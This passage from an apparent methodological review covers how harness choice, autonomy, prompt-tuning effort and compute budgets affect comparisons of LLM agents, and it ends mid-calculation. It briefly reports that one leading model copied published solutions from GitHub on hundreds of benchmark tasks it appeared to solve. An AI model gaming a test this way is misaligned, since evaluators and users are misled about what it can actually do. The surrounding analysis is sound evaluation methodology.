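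Token use again varied more than accuracy, though only for some models. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent. GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million in every harness.

A harness designed for one kind of task usually does better on it than a general one. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,730 runs across nine benchmarks. On some of these benchmarks, it tests the same models in both a specialised and a generalist harness. The specialised harness did better in 11 of 12 comparisons on a small set of GitHub issues and in 9 of 12 on reproducing the results of research papers. The generalist harness cost less in 20 of these 24 comparisons.

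The size of these gaps is harder to establish. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports gaps on the GitHub issues of 34 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 34 for GPT-5 and nearly 48 for o4-mini, and cites the leaderboard as the source. But Kapoor and colleagues don't list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models in their paper, so at least that figure probably comes from a later version of the online leaderboard.

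In another of the leaderboard's examples, a set of web-browsing tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use cost $1,577 and GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171, but their scores were only two points apart. Because both the model and the harness changed, this comparison can't show that the harness caused the ninefold difference in cost. The same tasks show that the best harness depends on the model, since Claude models scored higher in Browser-Use and OpenAI's models scored higher in SeeAct.

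### Is the harness more important than the model?

Zhang and colleagues argue that, on long tasks and among leading models of similar strength, the harness often affects an agent's score more than the model does. Their argument borrows from control theory, the study of systems that use feedback to correct themselves. Because the harness controls what information the model receives and retains, the model can correct a mistake only if the harness returns the result of its action. A stronger model may make fewer mistakes, but they argue that what happens after a mistake depends on the harness.

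Some of the public figures come from companies describing their own products. LangChain, which makes agent software, reported that improvements to its own agent raised its score on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench from 52.8% to 66.5%. Vercel, a web-hosting company, reported that an agent went from 80% to 100% after 13 of its 15 tools were removed. The figures on the original SWE-Bench Pro come from Morph, which sells WarpGrep, a search tool that adds about two points according to those figures. Companies have little reason to publish changes that failed. The research group Epoch AI, a more independent source, reports differences between harnesses of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking on another set of GitHub issues.

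On Morph's leaderboard, six leading models differed by only 4.9 points in one standard harness, whereas moving Claude Opus 4.5 from that harness to Claude Code raised its score by 9.5 points, from 45.9% to 55.4%. Dan and colleagues later repaired or discarded 480 of the 731 tasks in this version of the benchmark because of defects. Some agents could also look up the answers. One leading model copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it solved only 237 of those when GitHub was blocked. Better web access could therefore raise a harness's score without making it better at fixing bugs. Nobody has shown that web access explains the 9.5-point gain, but the possibility makes the gain weak evidence about harness design.

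Zhang and colleagues also ran their own experiment, testing three models in three harnesses on 100 GitHub issues. They ran each combination twice, with a limit of 50 steps. The minimal harness appended every step to the context and gave the model raw error messages. The improved one summarised old steps, offered fewer tools and retried failed tool calls. The full one added checks after each step and could return to an earlier state when something went wrong.

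| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5. The variance of each model's scores across harnesses, averaged over the models, was 7.8 times the variance across models.

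That ratio depends heavily on which models and harnesses were used. The researchers selected models that were almost tied on a public coding leaderboard, at 45.4, 45.3 and 44.6, and designed the harnesses to differ. Those choices suit a claim about similar models, but they also make a high ratio likely. The experiment also produced six of nine possible reversals in the ranking of a pair of models. Three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, or one success in 200 attempts.

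The same formula gives very different answers when applied to the scores from the other experiments:

| Experiment | Harness variance divided by model variance |
|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, three nearly tied models | 7.8 |
| Starace, harder questions, the three strongest models | 2.5 |
| Vats and Golev, two models | 0.7 |
| Starace, harder questions, all five models | 0.3 |
| Dan and colleagues, three models | 0.2 |

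The two rows for Starace are the most revealing because they use the same harnesses and questions. Adding two weaker models, Sonnet and Haiku, makes a harness effect that looks dominant into a minor one. The ratio depends on which models and harnesses are compared, so it can't show in general whether the model or the harness matters more.

Zhang and colleagues say their thesis would be falsified if an experiment with long tasks and comparable models found that models mattered more than harnesses. The results of Dan and colleagues come close, but Inkling is clearly weaker than the other two models, so a defender of the thesis could say that the three were not comparable. Without Inkling, the two variances are nearly equal, and both are small enough that chance could account for them. The two remaining models are strong and solved nearly everything in any of three competent harnesses. This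 is consistent with the thesis, but it shows how little the harness can matter when the tasks are easy for the model.

The quality of the harnesses explains a good part of the disagreement. The minimal harness in the 100-issue experiment had no way to shorten its history or recover from a failed tool call, and its runs often failed because they ran out of steps or lost track of relevant information. Pi, OpenCode and mini-swe-agent, by contrast, are working tools people already use. Replacing a poor harness with a good one should help more than replacing one good harness with another.

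The effect of configuration also depends on the task. A coding agent can use a command line to search, edit and test, so it can do without most specialised tools. A model answering a question that depends on web pages has fewer alternatives if its browser works badly. Safety benchmarks may be even less sensitive to configuration than these tasks. Starace cites *Safety under scaffolding* (2026), in which Gringras collected 62,808 results from six leading models in four deployment configurations. According to Starace, the harness had little effect on measured safety once the evaluation format stayed constant. Format matters because changing the answer format alone can change a score, as it did for Phi-4 on the graph questions.

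Newer models may also do work that earlier models needed a harness to do. In the 100-issue experiment, the full harness improved results mainly by checking the model's work before it submitted a patch. In the more recent runs by Dan and colleagues, GLM-5.3 spent 30–58% of its time testing, building and checking code, and Kimi K3 spent 30–42%, whichever harness they used. Testing after the last edit was associated with roughly double the odds of success. These results suggest that the ability to recover from mistakes comes partly from the model. Zhang and colleagues answer the objection that better models need harnesses less by arguing that harnesses have grown more elaborate as models have improved. They also report that automated tuning of a harness still raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench from 69.7% to 77.0%. Both positions can be true if better models need less help on familiar tasks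 while developers keep giving them harder ones.

For the calendar team, a lead of 15 bugs is about as large as the effect of replacing a poor agent harness with a good one. The lead would be more convincing if the agent kept most of it in a second harness and against a second script written by someone else.

### When the model gets more or less to decide

Far fewer studies change how much the model decides, and those that do usually change something else as well. The best-known early case involves SWE-agent and Agentless, two systems for fixing GitHub issues. SWE-agent lets the model choose its own commands for searching and editing a repository. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, credits SWE-agent with the first experimental evidence that a better interface can substantially raise a model's score without changing the model.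 Agentless, published in 2024, follows a set workflow of locating the fault, drafting patches and selecting one. When both systems used GPT-4o, Agentless fixed more issues and cost less.

That result showed that an agent is not automatically better than a script. It does not isolate the effect of a fixed order of steps, because Agentless also drafted several patches and chose among them. The result also comes from GPT-4o, an older model that was much worse at long sequences of actions than current models are. Claude Opus 5 now solves 99.4% of the repaired SWE-Bench Pro tasks as an agent in Claude Code, but nobody has published results for it running a script on those tasks, so whether a script would now fall behind is unknown.

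In *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025), Milsom compared what he calls high-autonomy and low-autonomy versions of 12 office tasks. GPT-4o did the tasks in the OpenHands harness, working in a simulated firm with a file store, a client database and a chat system. The high-autonomy version of each task briefly described the desired outcome, while the low-autonomy version spelled out the work in detail.

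| | High autonomy | Low autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks fully solved | 2 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Intermediate checks passed | 24 of 49 | 34 of 49 |
| Average number of steps | 10.8 | 12.3 |
| Average cost per task | $0.137 | $0.124 |

The two versions differed in their written brief. In both, the model chose its own actions, with the same tools and no approval step. The version with the more detailed brief solved twice as many tasks at a slightly lower cost, but that result can't be attributed simply to less autonomy. In a task about the beneficiaries of a trust, the detailed brief gave the location of local copies of the files, listed five steps in order, added a column to the required output and included an instruction not to download anything twice. The file locations are extra information, while the list of steps resembles a fixed workflow, although nothing forced the model to follow it.

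The pattern of gains suggests that most of the improvement came from the information in the detailed brief. On a task about adding up a client's assets, the agent passed 20% of the checks with the short brief and 100% with the detailed one. With the short brief, it had never opened the three files that held the figures. The detailed brief made no difference on three tasks that depended on sending messages or arranging a meeting, because the agent still could not operate the chat and calendar tools reliably. The difference of two solved tasks out of 12 could also be due to chance. Milsom's result is better evidence for writing clear instructions than for restricting an agent.

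*Behavioral Controllability of Agentic Models for Information Extraction* (Zhang, Chen and Feng, 2026) addresses the question more directly. It compares a fixed workflow with two agent versions on the task of finding the datasets mentioned in 50 conference papers and recording details such as a name, a description and a link. The fixed workflow read each paper, then asked the model for the paper's details, the names of datasets, and information about each dataset in turn. The agent versions used the same model, PDF-reading software, prompt templates and output format, but added a memory of earlier papers and a reflection step that scored each result and could trigger a retry. One version used written rules for the scoring, and in the other the model also reflected on the results.

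Zhang, Chen and Feng report that having the model reflect changed the process a great deal but improved the output only modestly. Even that gain is hard to interpret, because they had no complete list of the datasets in the papers. They could count records and filled-in fields but could not tell how many records were right or how many datasets were missing. They also ran each configuration only once. The model, openPangu-Embedded-7B, has 7 billion parameters (trained weights), which is very small by current standards, and a model of that size may be poor at judging its own work.

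Most importantly, the tested agents also followed a fixed plan. They read the paper, extracted its details, and listed and described its datasets in the same order as the workflow. The experiment therefore measures what reflection, retries and memory add to a script, but not the effect of letting the agent choose its next step. The researchers also designed a version in which a planner chooses among twelve tools based on what it has found so far. They published its specification and a test plan, but no results.

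## How can prompt tuning and engineering effort be made equal?

Suppose the calendar team saw its agent fail on several bugs and kept revising the prompt. After a month, the team had tried 50 versions of the agent's prompt but only one version of the script. If the agent leads by a few points, the 49 extra attempts might fully explain the lead.

### What the best of fifty prompts is worth

If the scores of different prompt versions follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of n versions has an expected score of μ + σeₙ, where eₙ is the expected maximum of n random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With a σ of 3 points, the best of 10 versions will typically look 4.6 points better than average (e₁₀ ≈ 1.54), and the best of 50 about 6.7 points better (e₅₀ ≈ 2.25). A script with only one version would therefore appear about 6.7 points worse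 than an equally good arm that used the best of 50.

Part of this gain does not carry over to new bugs. A version can score well because it is good or because it happens to suit these bug reports, and picking the top score selects for both. If σ² is the sum of the variance from real differences between versions and the variance from noise, the gain on new bugs is the apparent gain multiplied by the fraction of σ² that comes from real differences. The table is based on the assumption that half of σ² is noise.

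| Versions tried | Apparent gain over the average | Gain that survives on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 10 | 4.6 points | 2.3 points |
| 50 | 6.7 points | 3.4 points |

Testing on new tasks removes the noise but not the remaining 3.4 points. The agent's prompt is better by that much, but the script might have improved as much with the same tuning effort. A researcher therefore cannot attribute those points to autonomy, although a manager choosing between the two systems can still count them.

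With few tasks, the noise can be much larger. Liu, Wang and colleagues (*How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, 2026) calculate that a score on 10 questions from SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, has a standard error of about 15 points. Scoring every version of a prompt on the same tasks helps, because a hard task then tends to lower all the scores. When the researchers drew new tasks at every step instead, the final prompts scored 1.4 points lower on average.

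The usual safeguard is a development set, a set of tuning tasks kept separate from the tasks used for the final score. The calendar team could tune both configurations on last year's bugs and test them once on this year's. Changing a prompt after seeing the final scores turns the test tasks into development tasks.

A harness from outside the team may already have been tuned on the test tasks. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) warn in *SWE-rebench* that developers often tune agent harnesses on parts of SWE-bench, a popular set of GitHub issues, and may unintentionally overfit to it. This could give the agent an unfair advantage over a newly written script. They propose continually collecting new issues from GitHub, which also helps when models have seen the old ones in training.

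### One prompt, many prompts, or years of work

A single call has one prompt to tune, plus the rule that selects which files go into it. A fixed workflow has a prompt for every stage, and people must also choose the stages, their order, and what happens when one fails. A change to an early stage can disrupt a later one.

Tuning several prompts is harder than tuning one because a wrong final answer doesn't reveal which prompt caused it. *AgentGrad* (Chu, Seo et al., 2026) addresses this problem in multi-agent systems. When a run fails, its software reruns it with a hint, based on the correct answer, in the last agent's prompt. If that doesn't fix the result, it tries the agent before, and so on back to the first. It then rewrites the prompt of the agent whose hint fixed the answer. A five-stage script has the same problem, and an engineer who tunes it by hand has to find the faulty prompt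 herself.

A vendor's agent harness has years of earlier tuning behind it, which can remain useful even when the model is new. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) tuned prompts using the small model Qwen3 8B and then gave them unchanged to GPT-4.1 Mini, whose average score on six benchmarks rose from 53% to 62%. Tuning transfers less well to new kinds of task. Liu and colleagues found that prompts raised scores by 7.1 points on the task they had been tuned for but lowered them by 0.3 points on average on four others. A coding harness should therefore keep much of its head start on the calendar bug, but perhaps not on insurance claims. The vendor may also have trained the model to work in that harness, an advantage that a rival cannot reproduce by tuning prompts.

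An older result suggests how much accumulated effort can matter. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simple harness on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench. It solved about 33% of the problems, while the best public harness known to use the same model solved 62.2%. They call these low and high elicitation, where elicitation means improving the performance of a model that has already finished training.

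The 29-point gap is between two agent harnesses, so it doesn't measure the value of autonomy. It isn't all due to prompts either, because the best harnesses typically gave the model more tools or more computation, and often had separate prompts for isolating the bug and writing tests. The 62.2% is the best of many public attempts, so the best-of-n calculation applies to it too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and stronger ones have scored almost the same in several competent harnesses.

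Pimpale and colleagues forecast a gap of 33 points between low and high elicitation on SWE-bench Verified by January 2026, but only 11 points on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. They think the Cybench gap is smaller because far fewer people had worked on getting good scores on it. If so, the gap depends partly on how popular a benchmark is.

### No tuning, equal hours, or rival teams

The simplest way to equalize tuning effort is to do no tuning. Badertdinov and colleagues do this when they compare models, giving each one the same minimal agent harness, the same prompts and its developer's recommended settings. They accept that some models would score higher with a harness or prompt tailored to them.

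This works less well for comparing configurations, because they can't all use identical prompts. For example, the prompt for the third stage of a script has no counterpart in a single call. Each arm needs its own first draft, which is one random draw from the possible prompts. If the scores of first drafts have a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of 3√2, or about 4.2 points. Two equally good arms would then differ by more than 4.2 points in about a third of such experiments. Writing several first drafts per arm and averaging their scores would reduce this variation. A vendor's harness can't be included in an untuned comparison, because nobody can remove the tuning it already contains.

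Equal engineer hours seem fairer and resemble how companies work, but ten hours on a single call all go into one prompt, while ten hours on a five-stage script must also cover the code. An engineer who tunes both arms also applies what she learns about the tasks from the first arm to the second. To offset this, she could alternate between the arms, or half of the engineers could start with each. Skill is harder to equalise. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a British government guide, describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and finds that current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. The institute asks its researchers to set a proper baseline, run a pilot study, prevent data leakage, and report both positive and negative results. A log of failed attempts is especially useful here because it shows how many versions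 each arm had.

Experimenters can also give each configuration to a separate team that wants it to win. This guards against the careless baselines that an agent's own developers may write. With only one team per configuration, however, the better team may win with the worse configuration. Using several teams for each would let experimenters separate the effect of the team from that of the configuration, but would cost several times as much. Public leaderboards are an uncontrolled version of this contest, and the difference between SWE-bench Verified and Cybench suggests what happens when entrants choose where to focus their effort.

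### Handing the tuning to software

An automatic prompt optimizer, such as GEPA, is a program that writes new prompts, tests them and keeps the best. Using one avoids the bias that can arise when a person tires of tuning one arm or hopes another will win, and the experimenter can set its budget exactly.

One of the systems on which Agrawal and colleagues test it answers questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one document. The system searches with the user's question, summarises what it finds, and asks the model to write a second search query. At first, the prompt for the second query was a single line telling the model to produce a query from the question and the summary. GEPA improves such a system as follows:

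1. It divides the training tasks into a feedback set and a selection set, and scores the original prompts on the selection set.
2. It picks a version to improve. Only versions with the top score on at least one selection task are eligible, and those that lead on more tasks have a higher chance. Always picking the overall leader tends to get the search stuck.
3. It runs that version on a small batch of feedback tasks, recording the model's steps, the scores and any written feedback, such as error messages.
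4. A language model reads the record and rewrites one of the system's prompts. The prompts take turns.
5. GEPA runs the new version on the same batch. If the score rises, it keeps the version and scores it on the whole selection set.
6. When the budget runs out, it returns the version with the highest average on the selection set.

The resulting prompt for the second query is long. It tells the model to look for whatever the first search missed rather than paraphrase the question. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

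Tuning with GEPA raised the system's score on separate test questions from 38% to 69% with GPT-4.1 Mini, and from 42% to 62% with Qwen3 8B, where the budget was 6,871 runs. The system is essentially a fixed workflow, so these gains show that an untuned script can score far below a tuned one. An agent that beat the untuned version by 15 points might have lost to the tuned version.

GEPA changes only the prompts. The tools and the order of the steps stay as people built them, so equal optimizer budgets equalise prompt tuning but not the rest of the engineering. If the HotpotQA script needed a third search, GEPA could not add one. To test the scripted approach fairly, an experimenter would have to write several scripts and tune each one.

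### Equal budgets, in which unit?

The studies that match tuning budgets compare optimizers with one another, not agents with bounded systems. They can still help in deciding how to match two arms, because they show how much the results depend on what the experimenter counts toward the budget.

Liu and colleagues measure tuning effort by counting calls to the model whose prompt is being tuned. They gave six optimizers 250 calls each on seven benchmarks with five models, starting from the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." GEPA returned this prompt unchanged in 86% of its runs, because its first pass over the selection set can use up the whole budget. Their own optimizer, BudgetAPO, returned it unchanged in 13%. BudgetAPO averaged 63.5%, compared with 61.5% for the next best optimizer and 59.0% for the original prompt. The budget excludes calls to the second model, which writes the new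 prompts, so extra reasoning about each rewrite does not count toward the 250 calls.

The 86% is a serious concern for a comparison of arms, because one arm can receive the same budget as the other and still go untuned. Measuring the budget in calls also penalises arms that make many calls per task. With 250 calls, an optimizer can test a single-call prompt on 250 tasks but a ten-call workflow on only 25. Counting complete runs instead gives each arm 250 tasks, but tuning the workflow then takes about ten times as many calls.

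*Semantic Feature Analysis* (David, Mulian and colleagues, 2026) measures tuning effort in dollars. It compares its own method, which edits prompts after analysing records of earlier runs, with five optimizers and a control in which a model rewrote the prompt once. Every method had the same spending cap and training tasks, and was scored on separate test tasks. A run cost about $0.009 on three benchmarks and $0.22 on GAIA, where it could take up to 50 steps. The lowest cap for GAIA was $6.98, enough for about 32 GAIA runs or about 775 of the cheaper runs.

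At that cap, all five optimizers returned the original GAIA prompt, which scored 70.0%, while the new method scored 75.2%. But David and colleagues based the caps on the cost of their own analysis, and they didn't count collecting the initial records toward any method's cap. They argue that every method needs such runs to establish a baseline. The exemption still helps their method most, because those records are its input. With only 42 test tasks, none of its leads over an individual optimizer on GAIA was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

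Measuring effort by time can give a different answer from measuring it by runs or cost. Chu and colleagues limit the number of runs and report time and cost separately. Their optimizer took 2.5 times less time than the next-best methods on average, but cost only 21.8% less. Much of a time difference can depend on how many runs the software carries out in parallel, which is a poor measure of how well anyone has tuned a configuration. Counting tokens avoids that problem, and the count doesn't change when a provider cuts its prices. But output tokens usually cost more than input tokens, and harnesses may count cached text differently.

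Dollars are probably the best main unit for the tuning budget when a team is choosing a system, since they cover spending on both the tested model and the model that writes the prompts. A researcher should also report the number of complete runs, because an agent whose runs are expensive may get too few attempts to improve under a dollar cap. Whatever the unit, the cap should be high enough for the optimizer to test at least a few new prompt versions in every arm.

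The choice of prompt optimizer can also favour one arm. David and colleagues found that the best method depended strongly on the benchmark. The one-shot rewrite did well on instruction following, but on HotpotQA it cut the score from 41% to 21% at the highest budget. Trying two optimizers on every arm and keeping the prompt that scores best on development tasks would partly protect against this, as long as the original prompt is also a candidate.

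### Score against effort

Each of these remedies compares the configurations at a single level of effort, and a different level might produce a different winner. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) therefore recommends plotting the expected best score against the number of trials. It developed the method for training settings in language processing, but a trial can also be a prompt version.

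Suppose an experimenter has tried N randomly chosen versions and recorded their scores on development tasks. Let P̂(V ≤ v) be the share of versions that scored v or less, and P̂(V < v) the share that scored less than v. The estimated best score after n trials is

Ê[V*ₙ] = Σᵥ v · (P̂(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P̂(V < v)ⁿ),

where the sum runs over the different scores. The first power is the probability that all n draws score at most v, and the second is the probability that they all score less. Their difference is the probability that the best draw scores exactly v.

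If four versions fix 40, 44, 46 and 50 bugs, the formula gives their average, 45, for n = 1. For n = 2, the best draw is 40, 44, 46 or 50 with probability 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 or 7/16 respectively, so the expected best is 47. The experimenter can compute the whole curve from trials she has already run.

The formula allows the same version to be drawn twice, which makes the estimate too low. Averaging the better score over the six pairs of different versions gives 47.7 instead of 47. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, prove that the original estimator is biased, find that it tends to underestimate, and derive an unbiased alternative. The difference is small when the number of trials is much larger than n.

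In one example from Dodge and colleagues, a simple classifier beats a neural network at judging the sentiment of sentences when each gets fewer than about 10 tuning trials, but loses when each gets more. Comparing them only at 5 trials or only at 50 would not have shown this reversal. The same could happen between a single call, which may reach its best prompt quickly, and a workflow, which has more to tune.

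The formula assumes independent trials, so it doesn't apply to an optimizer like GEPA, whose later prompts build on earlier ones. An experimenter has to run such an optimizer afresh at several budgets. Liu and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-20B at seven budgets between 100 and 400 calls, which took 882 runs. GEPA scored between 59% and 60% up to 300 calls, then rose to 64.3% at 350, once the budget covered its first scoring pass on most benchmarks. BudgetAPO already scored 64.9% with 100 calls. On HotpotQA, David and colleagues' method ranked fifth at the lowest dollar cap and first at the highest.

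If the agent's curve lies above the script's at every budget, the calendar team needn't worry much about whether it tuned the two equally. If both curves have levelled off, more tuning of the same kind is unlikely to change the result. If the curves cross, the better configuration depends on how much tuning the team can do. The main objection is the cost of all these runs, especially for agents, but even three budgets per arm are much more informative than one.

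### A single agent tuned against a divided system

The most careful attempt to tune one arm towards another's budget is a pilot on value added tax. In *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, Santos (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 invented invoices for sales within and between European countries. For each invoice, the model had to classify the goods or services, identify which country's rules apply, look up the rate, check for exemptions, and decide whether the supplier or the customer accounts for the tax. A rule-based program supplied the correct answers.

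A single agent did all five tasks in whatever order it chose. In the other configurations, a program without a language model passed the tasks in a fixed order to one, two, three or five workers, each running the same model. Santos presents this as a comparison of a single agent with multi-agent systems. The fixed task order makes the other configurations much like a fixed workflow, but their workers choose their own tool calls, and the study isn't a direct test of an agent against a bounded system.

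Each configuration handled 40 cases five times. The systems with two and three workers did best, but they also used more tokens than the single agent, so their lead might have come from longer prompts instead of the division of work. Before seeing the results, Santos had chosen the two-worker system as the reference for testing this. The test involved re-tuning the single agent on eight separate development cases until its token use per case was within 10% of the reference. The re-tuned prompt had a longer role description, an instruction to work in a scratchpad, and three worked examples. This made the two configurations' token use similar, but did not ensure that they received the same tuning effort.

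| Configuration | Accuracy | Tokens per case |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.755 | 11,899 |
| One worker | 0.720 | 11,317 |
| Two workers | 0.830 | 14,590 |
| Three workers | 0.830 | 13,591 |
| Five workers | 0.770 | 15,845 |
| Single agent, tuned towards the two-worker budget | 0.765 | 13,230 |
| Single agent, tuned towards the three-worker budget | 0.760 | 12,864 |

The re-tuned agent was 6.5 points less accurate than the two-worker system, with a 95% interval from 16.5 points worse to 2.5 points better. Santos had preregistered that if the difference was not significant and the interval included zero, the paper would report that prompt budget could explain the two-worker system's lead. Both conditions held. Santos calls the result inconclusive rather than evidence of no difference, and estimates that a full study would need about 90 cases.

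The extra tokens don't look like a good explanation. They raised the single agent's accuracy by only one point. The last row of the table is effectively a repeat of that test, because the tuning procedure moved in coarse steps and selected the same prompt for both budgets. The test is weaker evidence of what better tuning could do. In the main experiment, 30 of the single agent's 49 wrong runs first went wrong when it chose the country, and this remained its most common first mistake after tuning. The procedure made the prompt longer without targeting that mistake. An optimizer that reads failures, as GEPA does, might have done better with the same number of tokens.

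The development set was also limited. It had no exempt items, although these made up about a fifth of the items in the final cases. Two measurements of the selected prompt's token use on the development set differed by roughly 15%. On the first attempt, the tuning step did not run, and the harness used the untuned prompt without warning. Santos reran both tests and changed the harness so that it stops with an error when the tuned prompt is missing.

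## How should spending on computation be matched?

Even when the calendar team has tuned both configurations equally, one run of the agent may use as much computation as a hundred single calls. If the agent fixes 60 bugs and a single call fixes 45, the extra 15 might come from the agent's freedom to choose its steps or from the additional computation. To find out, the team has to decide how to measure computation and then give a bounded configuration a comparable amount.

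### Why an agent run costs so much

A model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness resends the growing record of the run at every step. Suppose the prompt has c tokens, and each step adds m tokens of model text and tool output. Step 1 reads c tokens, step 2 reads c + m, and step n reads c + (n − 1)m. Together, the n steps read

nc + mn(n − 1)/2

input tokens. With 30 steps, a prompt of 3,000 tokens and 800 new tokens per step, the total is 90,000 + 348,000 = 438,000, the input of 146 single calls. The second term grows with the square of n, so a 60-step run reads 3.6 times as much as a 30-step run, unless the harness shortens the record.

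Providers usually charge less for cached text. In this example, only 26,200 of the 438,000 tokens are new when the model reads them. If cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, the agent's input costs about as much as the input for 22 single calls.

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the token use of eight models in the OpenHands harness, running each model four times on each of 500 real GitHub issues. Input tokens accounted for most of the cost, even with caching. The agents used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a model answering a one-round question about code. That ratio compares different tasks, so it does not show how the cost of fixing the same bug would differ between agentic and bounded configurations.

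### Tokens, dollars, minutes or calls

How many single calls should the calendar team compare with one agent run? Suppose the model writes 300 of the 800 tokens added at each step, a single call writes 2,000 tokens, output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, and both arms get the cache discount.

| What the team makes equal | Single calls allowed against one 30-step run |
|---|---|
| Output tokens | 4 |
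| Dollars | 10 |
| Model calls | 30 |
| Input and output tokens together | 89 |
| Input tokens | 146 |
| Test runs | One for each test run the agent made, if the tests check every patch |
| Elapsed time | As many as the provider will run in parallel |

No number of single calls matches the agent run in every row. Ten single calls cost as much as the agent run, but they are a third as many calls, use a ninth of the tokens and probably take a small fraction of the time. The experimenter has to choose which resource to equalise and report the others.

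Counting calls is easy but misleading, because the agent's last call reads 26,200 tokens while a single call reads 3,000. Counting all tokens gives a reread token the same weight as a newly written one. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) found that a customer-service agent in their pilot read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. They therefore matched output tokens, including hidden reasoning, because matching total tokens would mostly have counted duplicated prompts against one system. Elapsed time matters mainly when a user is waiting.

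Dollars are the obvious unit here too for a manager choosing a system. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) argue that a developer who buys model calls cares about their price, and that substitutes such as parameter counts can mislead. They advise researchers who study models to avoid dollars, because prices change and large firms get lower ones. Tokens are a more stable unit for measuring what autonomy itself contributes, provided the experimenter reports input, cached and output tokens separately. Yang and Shi calculate that ignoring the cache discount would have overstated the cost of one of their agents by 42%.

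### Ten attempts and someone to choose

Repeated sampling, which means repeating a single call and keeping one of the answers, is an obvious way to use an agent's budget without an agent. If each call fixes a bug with probability 0.3 and the draws are independent, ten calls all fail with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so at least one of the ten patches is correct about 97% of the time.

The calculation assumes a 30% chance on this particular bug. A 30% success rate over 100 bugs could also mean that the model always fixes the same 30 and never the other 70, in which case ten calls fix no more bugs than one. Real tasks lie between these two cases. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a paper on fair comparisons with multi-agent systems, took 16 samples per question from a small Llama model on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. Correctness had a correlation of 0.49 between samples for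 the same question. Averaging k samples with correlation ρ reduces the noise as much as averaging k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones, so these 16 reduced it about as much as two independent samples would.

Picking the correct patch also requires a selector, which is a rule, test or model that chooses one answer. Without a good selector, the 97% is of little use.

Majority voting picks the most common answer and needs no knowledge of the task. A right answer with 30% of the votes can win if the wrong answers scatter, but it loses if 40% of the samples make the same mistake. Voting suits numbers and multiple-choice letters better than patches, because two correct patches can be written differently. Even so, *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code, reports that Agentless picks among its patches by majority vote. Prometheus asks a model up to ten times which candidate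 patch is best, and stops once the leading patch can no longer lose.

Tests are better selectors when they cover the fault. The calendar program's existing tests presumably passed while the program was crashing on 29 February, so passing them again is little evidence that the crash is fixed. A person or the model has to write a test that reproduces the crash. An experimenter can avoid this problem by selecting with the hidden tests that also produce the final score, but that again gives only an upper limit. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) gives its sampling arm a perfect checker of this kind, which makes the arm a demanding comparison for an agent loop but unrealistic as a product.

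A model can also choose the best of several runs. In *EvoMAS* (2026), Hu, Zhang and colleagues ran a coding agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified. One run solved 33.6% of the issues, and the best of ten runs, as chosen by a model, solved 37.8%. If each run had an independent 33.6% chance of solving each issue, ten runs would include a correct patch for 98% of the issues. Either the runs kept failing on the same issues or the judge overlooked good patches, but we can't tell which from the published scores. Any selector's test runs and judging tokens should count toward the budget, and the agent should have access to the same checks.

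### What single calls achieve on an agent's budget

*AI Agents That Matter* argued for cost control in 2024 with a simple experiment. Kapoor and colleagues compared three complex coding agents that scored highly on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, with a simple retry method. This method called GPT-4 up to five times, raising the randomness of the output with each attempt and stopping once the code passed the example tests. None of the agents was significantly more accurate than the retry method, but Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more, and LATS cost over 50 times as much. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that accuracy alone can't identify a better agent design, because retrying also raises accuracy. They left open whether planning and debugging would help on harder tasks, such as repairing whole repositories.

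Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, used the same model and the same budget in both arms. They compared repeated single calls with SWE-agent, which had a terminal, on 216 programming-contest problems from Codeforces. The limits were $2 or 50 model calls per problem. The single calls solved more problems at every budget, whether it was measured in dollars or calls, even though the agent had the cache discount. The single calls also solved more problems than three separate agent runs that each had a third of the money.

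The main weakness of this result is the selector. Codeforces's official judge checked every sample, and one accepted sample was enough to count a problem as solved, whereas each agent run produced only one solution. Contestants who may submit repeatedly have such a judge, but a programmer fixing calendar software usually does not. The problems were also self-contained, so the agent's ability to explore a repository did not help.

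Dong and Shigida also derive a rule for spending a fixed budget. An attempt succeeds with probability p and costs c dollars, so a budget of C pays for C/c attempts. They all fail with probability

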